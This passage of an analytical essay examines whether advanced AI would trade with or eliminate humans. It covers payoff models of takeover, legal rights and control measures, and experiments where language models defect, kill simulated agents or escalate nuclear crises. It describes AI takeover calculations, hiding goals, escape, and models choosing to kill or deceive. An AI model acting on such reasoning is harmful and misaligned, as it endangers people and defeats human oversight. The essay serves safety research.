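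The AI still gains from hiring the person as it becomes more capable. If the chip becomes ten times better at finding primes and the formula still takes three minutes, hiring the person saves the AI 950 points. Salib and Goldstein, drawing on the economist Noah Smith, argue that trade could therefore continue long after AI systems surpass people at everything.

Whether an AI gains by keeping people alive depends on which resource limits it. People do not need advanced chips to live, so an AI short of chips can gain by leaving some work to them. But people do need energy. If the energy that supports the person during those ten hours were worth 200 points to the AI, the AI would do better to take the energy and service its own server, gaining 200 points and losing only 95. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and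 let people starve.

They add that an AI might trade with people just to obtain their resources, but this gives it a reason for peace only until it has them.

### When taking beats trading

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that people often expect comparative advantage to prove more than it does. The principle, which goes back to the economist David Ricardo, shows that two parties can both gain by trading what they have, but not that the stronger party would gain more by trading than by taking everything. Yudkowsky points out that it did not save horses from the glue factory once people had cars. It also did not guarantee that Europeans would profit more from trading with Native Americans than from taking their land, since the land could be worth more than its inhabitants' labour.

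Yudkowsky's main example is sunlight. Earth intercepts only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, but he argues that an AI collecting the rest would not spare Earth's share just because it is small. He points out that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and that Arnault would not send a stranger $77 just because he could easily afford it. People could try to trade for the sunlight, but they would have to use it to produce something worth more to the AI than what the AI could make with the same light.

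Benson-Tilsen and Soares had earlier built a mathematical model of this choice in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). It divides the universe into regions, which an agent can change in different ways. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI risk, summarises two of the model's predictions in its announcement *New paper* (2015). The first is that agents will trade only while trade gives them more than taking resources "by force or other means". The second is that a powerful agent will have reason to reshape the regions where people live, unless it intrinsically values the state of those regions.

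Suppose people hold resources worth 10 points to an AI, and buying them would give it a net gain of 4. If seizing them would use up 7 points' worth of resources, the AI would gain only 3 by force, so it prefers to buy. If seizing them would use up only 3, it would gain 7, so it prefers force. An AI with the same goals can therefore switch from trading to taking because fighting has become easier.

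This does not tell us what any particular AI will do. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but warns that the claim may not predict much, because we cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give it. For example, an AI might have to choose between a rich trading network that people help to run and sole control of a damaged economy, and it may not be clear which would give it more power.

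Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade promotes peace among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the claim that trade gives people something to lose. They are weaker evidence about a party that could permanently eliminate its trading partner, because neither side in these cases could easily do that.

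### Three tiers of AI power

Salib and Goldstein divide AI systems into three tiers by how each would fare in a conflict with people. They do not claim that trade would restrain every system.

| Tier | Position in a conflict | Effect of legal rights |
|---|---|---|
| Low power | People can reliably control the AI, whatever its goals | Little, because the AI poses no large threat |
| Moderate power | The AI has some chance of winning, but fighting is risky | May make trade better than fighting |
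| High power | The AI could reliably overpower humanity | None, because the AI needs nothing from people and risks nothing by attacking |

The moderate tier is very wide. It includes systems well above human level, as long as people can still harm them or do useful work for them. An AI that stays the same can also move between tiers if people become better or worse at defending themselves.

To show why even a strong AI might avoid war, Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect an average of 40 per cent of the original resources from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than that. The next table extends the example to unequal sides and more destructive wars.

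| AI's chance of winning | Resources destroyed by war | Least the AI would accept | Most people could keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% | 28% |
| 100% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 50% | 45% | 55% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | Nothing |

A bargain remains possible even if the AI is certain to win, as long as war would permanently destroy something it wants. But people's share shrinks as the AI becomes stronger. These figures show only the most people could keep, and the AI might offer them almost nothing.

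People could improve their position by making war more destructive for the AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI took over, which might harm the AI much more than it harmed people. They also point out that even an unreliable global off switch would make an attack riskier. Both are forms of retaliation, so they work only if the AI cannot disable them first.

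Salib and Goldstein conclude that an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it stopped caring about both the damage from war and the loss of trade. That seems right, but an AI that cared about both would still have reason to attack if it expected to do better by attacking than by keeping the peace. This could happen well before it becomes invulnerable or has no use for human labour.

They also argue that growing power may bring the two sides' interests closer together. For example, an AI that is short of energy might learn to build fusion reactors. Chips would then be its scarcest resource, and people would no longer compete with it for what it most needed. This could happen, but the AI might attack before the reactors were ready, or it might find a use for the extra energy and run short again.

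### Trade that pays for an attack

An AI with property rights could save its earnings and spend them on computing power, weapons or political influence. Each contract might benefit both sides and still bring the AI closer to the high tier. If people foresaw this, they might have reason to launch a preventive attack.

Salib and Goldstein reply that rights increase the danger only if the AI starts in the moderate tier, can use its rights to gain power, and gains enough to reach the high tier. In their model, a moderately powerful AI without rights will almost certainly end up in conflict with people, so at worst the rights postpone the conflict.

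This reply depends heavily on how likely the early conflict is. Suppose people would have an even chance of winning a war now but no chance against an AI in the high tier.

| Chance of early conflict without rights | People's chance of survival without rights | Rights improve it if the AI's chance of reaching the high tier and attacking is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
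| 20% | 90% | 10% |

The table assumes that rights prevent the early conflict and that people survive the conflict if they win it. Under Salib and Goldstein's assumption, rights are worth trying even if there is a substantial chance they lead to disaster later. Someone who thinks people could probably keep the AI under control without giving it rights should demand much stronger safeguards.

Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight or investing in weapons and political influence. It could also require them to record how they use computing power and share copies of their weights with regulators. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI escape control, because the violation might not yet have harmed anyone. Salib and Goldstein would also withhold some rights that people have, including privacy and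 unrestricted reproduction, since an AI could use privacy to hide new abilities and could copy itself far faster than people have children.

These duties are easier to enforce once an AI has something to lose, such as property that a court could take as a fine. An AI that expects to be deleted whatever it does has no reason to fear a fine. However, a court can collect a fine only from a party that cannot defeat the state enforcing the court's rulings. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that neither side can credibly promise not to capture or destroy the courts. Contract law can therefore protect a vaccine deal while something else deters an attack, but it cannot deter the attack by itself.

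### Law as a shared standard

Law may still help in another way, by shaping what each side expects. Once trade is worth more than 5,000 points, the players face much the same choice as in the earlier game of waiting or striking, where each prefers peace only if it expects the other to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein argue that legal rights could help the players settle on peace by signalling that people understand the gains from trade and intend to respect them.

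How much reassurance the players need depends on the value of trade. If each player expects a total of V from continued trade, and the other side attacks with probability p, then trading is worth (1 − p)V and attacking is worth 5,000(1 − p) + 1,000p. Trading is at least as good as attacking if p is at most (V − 5,000)/(V − 4,000).

| Value of continued trade | Highest chance of attack at which trading is still the best choice |
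|---|---|
| 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 83% |

If trade is worth barely more than an attack, as it is after 1,667 rounds in the original example, almost any doubt about the other side's intentions leads to war. A legal standard is most useful in such cases because it can reduce that doubt. But if L exceeds R and attacking is easy, an AI would prefer to attack even if it were certain that people were peaceful.

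A standard shared among several AI systems might restrain one that would gain by eliminating people. If they all rely on the same property law in dealing with one another, a system that seized human property could make the others doubt that their own was safe. They might then stop trading with it, as the outsiders do in the earlier example of shunning.

One case in Salib and Goldstein's notes suggests that this effect is real but may be too weak. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of many wealthy merchants of Jewish origin. Foreign traders then became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant, because they could not recover a loan if the Inquisition imprisoned the borrower. The damage to trade did not stop the Inquisition, which kept the assets it seized. AI systems could also avoid such damage by agreeing on a law that clearly protected their own property but not people's.

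### Deals while the AI is still weak

*Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay on an online forum, argues for offering AI systems legal freedoms before they can take over. A weak system with its own goals might otherwise try to hide those goals from its developers or escape. If it can own property and trade openly, it has less reason to do either. The essay recommends combining such freedoms with technical controls.

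Suppose a successful takeover would be worth 1,000 points to an AI, but an attempt has only a 5 per cent chance of success and failure leaves the AI with nothing. The attempt is then worth 50 points on average, so a guaranteed reward of 60 points for cooperating is better. But if the AI thinks people are only 70 per cent likely to deliver the reward, the offer is worth 42 points on average and the AI does better to attempt the takeover.

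Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could make their promises more believable by granting rights early, when they could still take everything the AI produces. Giving up some of that value would show that people were serious. Salib and Goldstein think the risk is small, because people could still control a weak AI and would probably withdraw its rights after a serious attack. But an AI might doubt the promise because people are willing to withdraw its rights.

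Such a deal can work even if L exceeds R, since the AI must weigh L by its chance of winning. But it works only for a time. If that chance rises from 5 to 50 per cent, a reward of 60 is no longer enough and the AI will want at least 500. Before then, people need to build defences or learn how to make AI systems that do not want to take over.

A critic replying to *Consider granting AIs freedom* argues that an AI that can own property and trade legally may still gain by committing crimes. In the critic's example, an AI could profit by secretly releasing a pandemic, with a 40 per cent chance of getting caught. If it would double its wealth by succeeding and lose everything if caught, it can expect to end up with 1.2 times what it had. The chance of getting caught would have to be at least 50 per cent to deter it.

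The essay's defender answers that people with different goals mostly live together peacefully, and that a roughly human-level AI would usually do better by trading than by risking imprisonment or deactivation. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips, for instance, could buy or manufacture them legally. The defender also cites Fearon's argument that rational opponents can usually find a bargain that both prefer to war.

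The critic responds that such a bargain would be extortion in the pandemic example. People would pay the AI not to release the disease, and it or another AI could return five minutes later with a larger demand. The critic also thinks that human society depends more on people's strong inner motivation to fit in than the defender allows, and that powerful AI systems may lack this motivation. The defender's case is therefore most convincing for an AI that authorities can reliably catch and punish.

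### Valuing people's survival for its own sake

An AI that cares about people has a reason to spare them even when it would gain materially by eliminating them. Suppose an AI earns 3 points per round alongside people and could earn 5 alone. If it values their survival at 2 or more points per round, it has no reason to attack, however patient it is and however certain of success. This holds even without a court to punish it or a rival to watch it.

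Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result makes an exception for this kind of value. Yudkowsky's figures suggest that even slight concern for people could be enough to save Earth's sunlight, since the AI would give up only about one part in 2.2 billion of its income. But to spare people, the AI would also have to leave them the planet's land and minerals, and perhaps accept some risk that they would build a rival AI, so its concern would have to outweigh all of these.

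The AI would also have to care about the right thing. An AI that valued only the continued existence of the human species could keep a few thousand people alive and use the rest of the planet for something else. One that valued human labour for its own sake would want people to keep working, but might not care whether they were free. Salib and Goldstein speculate that AI systems trained on human writing might come to prefer that people do certain tasks.

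Their proposal is meant for a world in which developers have not managed to give AI systems the right values. Partial success could still help, because an AI's concern for people adds to what it gains from trading with them. If the AI in the example counted the loss of people as only 1.5 points per round, extra trade worth 0.5 points would make up the difference. Without that concern, trade would have to supply all 2 points and keep doing so as the AI found better uses for everything people own.

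## What experiments with language models show

Salib and Goldstein, Yudkowsky and others argue about what an AI system would gain from trading or attacking. Experiments can show what existing systems do when they face such choices. In most of them, language models play repeated games in which no player can eliminate another. A smaller number include a lethal or irreversible move, which makes them more relevant to the question of elimination.

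### When the future gets shorter

For *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran Axelrod-style tournaments with language models among the players. Most tournaments started with 24 players, two copies each of ten fixed strategies (including tit for tat and permanent retaliation) and two models. Higher-scoring players gained copies after each of five phases. Before every move, the prompt gave the model the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the moves so far and the chance that the match would end after each round. It also included an instruction to maximize the model's total score.

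The next table shows how often the two newer models cooperated.

| Chance of ending after each round | w | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini played much as the theory predicts. It cooperated most of the time when the chance of another round was 0.9 or 0.75, which are above tit for tat's threshold of 2/3, and almost never when it was 0.25, where no strategy can sustain cooperation. In the shortest matches, Gemini grew from two copies to 16, while GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase.

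GPT-4o mini seems to have become more cooperative when matches were likely to end sooner, but the shorter matches may explain much of this. When a match has a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, about three-quarters of all moves are opening moves. A player that always opens with cooperation and defects only when provoked will therefore cooperate more often in shorter matches without changing its strategy. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once, so a chance result in an early phase could have affected the later ones.

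In other experiments, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cooperated at about the same rate however likely another round was, according to the review of earlier work in *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026).

### The last round

A known last round tests what a player does once its partner can no longer punish it. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The data include 7,668 ten-round sequences of games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which the models knew which round was the last. Three patterns stand out:

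- Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost every time in the first round and still did so 57 per cent of the time in the last.
- Gemini 3 Pro started at 87 per cent and stayed above 54 per cent through the ninth round. In the tenth, it never cooperated.
- GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3 per cent of the time in every round.

People usually cooperate between 10 and 20 per cent of the time in the last round of such games.

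Gemini 3 Pro's pattern is the most worrying for a weaker party, because its fairly cooperative play over nine rounds gave no sign that it would defect in the tenth. Its written reasoning often mentioned trust and reputation until the ninth round, then turned to strategy and defection. But defecting in the last round of the usual prisoner's dilemma gains only 2 points and does no lasting harm to the partner, so a model that does this might still refuse to destroy someone.

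Claude's pattern has two possible explanations. The model may value cooperation in itself, or it may not have worked out that the last round removes the threat of punishment. Affonso favours the first but accepts that the experiment cannot rule out the second. The difference matters because a more capable model would be more likely to recognise when it could safely defect. The 57 per cent figure may also understate Claude's tendency to cooperate, since some opponents in the study were programs that always defected.

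### Playing with people

Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0, some against GPT-5.2 and the others against each other. Each person played seven matches with w at 0.8, far above the 0.35 needed for permanent retaliation to sustain cooperation at these payoffs.

Without communication, participants cooperated with the AI in 49 per cent of rounds. A single chat before each match raised this to 84 per cent, and a chat before every round raised it to 85 per cent. Participants who could chat before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less with another person than with the AI, although this gap had largely closed by the last three matches.

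GPT-5.2 played much like tit-for-tat. It opened with cooperation in at least 90% of matches and rarely defected first, but it punished defection for longer than people did. People caused almost all breakdowns in cooperation.

Participants trusted the AI more than they should have according to reciprocity theory. With chat before every round, the most common strategy was tit for tat against another person and unconditional cooperation against the AI, each used by about 40 per cent of players. Unconditional cooperation did them little harm against GPT-5.2, but a model that cooperated only under threat of punishment could exploit it. Participants also carried out only about half of their threats to punish a defection.

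### Which arrangements sustain cooperation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of making cooperation worthwhile for six models told to maximize their own points. The models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and each combination of players met three times. As in Tewolde's simulation described earlier, scores run from 0 for universal defection to 1 for full cooperation, and selection makes higher-scoring models more common.

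| Arrangement | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| One game, nothing added | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| New partners, with records that include earlier partners' histories | 0.23 | Not tested |
| New partners, with simpler records | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| A mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A mediator is a third party that players can let decide for them. It might cooperate for everyone if all players use it, and defect for those who use it if anyone stays out. Contracts make players pay each other depending on what they do, which can remove the gain from defecting, as damages do in the earlier vaccine example.

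The experiment supports Salib and Goldstein's claim that contracts can make small trades work. But its two most effective arrangements depend on an enforcer that no player can attack, so it cannot test whether contracts would survive if one party could overthrow the court.

Reputation did much worse, which weakens the hope that outsiders will shun an attacker. The models punished partners who had just defected, defecting against them at least 80 per cent of the time. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, so a good record brought little reward.

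Tewolde and colleagues also varied w between 0.7 and 0.9 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found little effect. The models may still have considered the future, because with the payoffs used here (3, 2, 1 and 0), both permanent retaliation and tit for tat can sustain cooperation once w reaches 0.5. A player following the theory could therefore have cooperated at every value tested. When partners changed, however, the models cooperated more if further rounds were less likely, the opposite of what the theory suggests.

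*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, agents that learn from their opponents' moves and respond well enough to what they learn eventually come close to an equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game. Kang tested the idea on Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, playing against itself in five games. But the equilibrium need not be cooperative, and the proof relies on the game continuing long enough for the agents to learn. An agent that can eliminate its opponent could end the game before they do.

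### Mistakes in the scoring

Some published results came from software errors. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) rechecked 1,855 games from their earlier study of seven models. They had limited the length of each reply, which caused some models to return empty answers, and the software replaced these with fixed moves without warning. The error affected every type of game and invalidated the results for Kimi K2.

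The original analysis also judged the repeated prisoner's dilemma by the wrong standard. Every match lasted 15 rounds, and the analysis treated cooperation as a departure from the theory, as if the models had known which round was the last. But the prompts did not specify when the game would end, so the models' high rate of cooperation, which averaged between 89 and 95 per cent even late in the match, was not irrational.

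### When a model can kill

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language models in a simulated world where they lose energy at every step and die when it runs out. Agents can look for energy, share it, reproduce, or "attack and kill other agents" to take their energy. The prompt describes these rules without giving the agents a goal.

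In the harshest version, two agents start next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no other source. Staying still uses 1 unit per step, so an agent that only stays still lasts about 20 steps. An agent that immediately kills the other and takes its energy can last about 40. Masumori and Ikegami ran this version with their default prompt and again after adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game."

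| Model | Attacks, default prompt | Attacks, "game" prompt | Sharing, default prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials for each model and prompt. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five of six trials with the default prompt and one of six with the "game" prompt. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about 8 per cent of the time.

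Masumori and Ikegami take the drop in GPT-4o's attacks as a sign that its aggression under the default prompt reflected a real survival instinct. A simpler explanation is that the model continues whatever kind of story the prompt seems to begin. Under the prompt, each agent must also describe its "thoughts and feelings", which may encourage it to act like a character in danger. Masumori and Ikegami say that larger models were more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in these trials.

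This version shows that some models will kill another agent without being told to. It shows little about reciprocity, because the two agents can produce nothing together and have almost no future to protect. A purely self-interested agent would attack, since the lone payoff, L, is higher than anything the agents could get by sharing, but five of the eight models did not attack.

In a longer simulation with more resources and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash also attacked, mostly when it was sharing less. This setup is closer to ordinary life than one with two starving agents, but it does not separate the effect of a longer future from the effect of more food.

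A case in *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) resembles the fear of a rival that drives pre-emptive attacks. The prompt told some agents to care about their own survival and reproduction. One of them decided that another agent of the same type was its most dangerous competitor and attacked it repeatedly from the second step. The victim spent its turns trying to arrange joint hunts with a group of cooperative agents. The group ignored it, killed it once it was weak, and killed the attacker five steps later. The attacker's actions had removed its most likely ally. This is one example, and the prompt's reference to reproduction may have suggested the idea of competitors.

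The start-up Emergence AI ran a larger simulation of five towns, each with ten agents who had to earn energy to survive. According to SAN's *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation*, all ten agents in the town run by Claude survived, with no recorded crimes. GPT-5 Mini's agents committed few crimes but died within a week because they failed to earn energy. Grok's agents committed 183 crimes before their town collapsed after four days.

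The fifth town mixed agents from all four companies. Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026) reports that only three of the ten survived, and that the Claude agents learned to steal and intimidate to stay alive. If that is accurate, a model's good behaviour among copies of itself is a poor predictor of how it will behave among other models. But each arrangement seems to have run only once, and a town's crime count is weak evidence of how many agents were eliminated, since the town run by Gemini had the most crimes, 683, and all its agents survived.

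### Voting players out

Several experiments make elimination part of the rules, so they are better evidence of how models coordinate an attack than of whether models would choose to attack. In the exclusion game in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), every agent must name another agent for removal in each round, and the group wins if it removes enough agents before time runs out. In *The Traitors* (2025), agents with the role of traitor choose another agent to eliminate each night.

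The voting games in *SocialGym* (2026) show that models can organise an elimination just by talking. After a model called on the others to vote out a particular player, its own next vote was against that player 83 per cent of the time (25 per cent by chance). The other players voted against the named player 65 per cent of the time (24 per cent by chance). GPT-5-mini was the most persuasive, and the players it first named were eliminated 69 per cent of the time.

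Nothing forced the models to keep to these calls. In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, the fear of being eliminated next can protect a weak player. That fear may therefore not be enough when the rules require someone to be eliminated.

### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) comes closest to varying how long play continues in a game with a decisive move. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played the leader of a nuclear-armed state. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, both sides announced an intended action and chose an actual one, which could be different. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The software sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action had been changed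 knew that this was an accident.

No model ever gave way or withdrew, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply, and conflict escalated faster when both sides had made their threats believable. These results count against relying on threats to deter such models. They also agree with earlier war games that Payne reviews, in which language models tended to escalate and were more aggressive than human experts.

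Nine games had no stated deadline and 12 did. Leaving out games against copies, the results imply the following records:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 was relatively passive when it saw no deadline but became much more aggressive when it faced defeat at a known time. This looks more like the ordinary shadow of the future, where a shorter game encourages defection, than like a patient player attacking because the future is long. But the deadline also meant that the side that was behind would lose if it waited. The scenarios differed in other ways, from disputes over resources to fears of a first strike. Winning is also a poor measure of willingness to attack, because it depends on what the opponent does.

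### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary both the chance of another round (w) and the possibility of elimination. Payne and Alloui-Cros vary w but not the possibility of elimination, while Masumori and Ikegami allow killing but do not vary w. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) varies how scarce resources are, which could affect the value of attacking but is not the same as changing w.

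The example of the patient attacker could fill this gap. A model would play the usual prisoner's dilemma against a program that retaliates for ever, and the prompt would describe the program's strategy. In some conditions, the model could also attack the program on the earlier terms, paying 10 points for an 80 per cent chance of eliminating it. A player that cares only about its total score should act as follows:

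| w | No elimination | Elimination, L = 2 | Elimination, L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| 0.8 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| 0.95 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Attack |

A model that attacked only in the bottom right condition would behave like the patient attacker. If it also attacked when L was 2, it would be responding to something other than the payoffs, perhaps the wording. If it never attacked, it might be unwilling to, or it might have miscalculated. Researchers could tell the last two explanations apart by separately asking the model which choice would earn the most points.

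A second version could let both players eliminate each other, which would add the fear of a first strike. To tell an attack rate of 10 per cent from one of 30 per cent reliably, researchers would need about 60 independent runs per condition, ten times as many as Masumori and Ikegami seem to have used. Researchers should also repeat the experiment with different descriptions of the moves.

### From games to conduct

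Small changes in how a prompt describes a game can greatly change how a model plays. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun reframed a bluffing game, GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate rose from 8 per cent to about 66 per cent, while Claude Haiku bluffed about 59 per cent of the time under both framings. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a single prompt how aggressive a model is, or even which of two models is more aggressive.

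Models have also been trained on a great deal of writing about these games. Tewolde and colleagues found that their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspect that this may be because it appears so often in training data. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that a model cannot look up the right move when matches end at random and some opponents are other language models. That rules out simple copying, but a model could still have learned from textbooks to cooperate when many rounds are likely to remain. If it applied this lesson to a game with elimination, it might look safer than it would be if it thought the problem through.

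These experiments also lack real stakes. An agent that dies in a simulation loses nothing outside it, and its points have no use once the game ends. If the prompt tells a model to maximize its score, defection may show only that the model follows instructions. Without a stated goal, the model has to infer the purpose of the exercise. A system controlling real money or weapons might be more careful than it is in a game, or more willing to attack because it had something to gain.

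These models learned to cooperate through their developers' training, not by surviving tournaments like Axelrod's. Affonso found that a model's developer was a better predictor of how often the model cooperated than its size or reasoning ability. The selection in *CoopEval* made some already trained models more common but did not change how any of them played.

Training can also quickly change how often models cooperate. In Affonso's data, cooperation fell from 50 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8 per cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash. Neither change would have been easy to predict from the earlier model's play.
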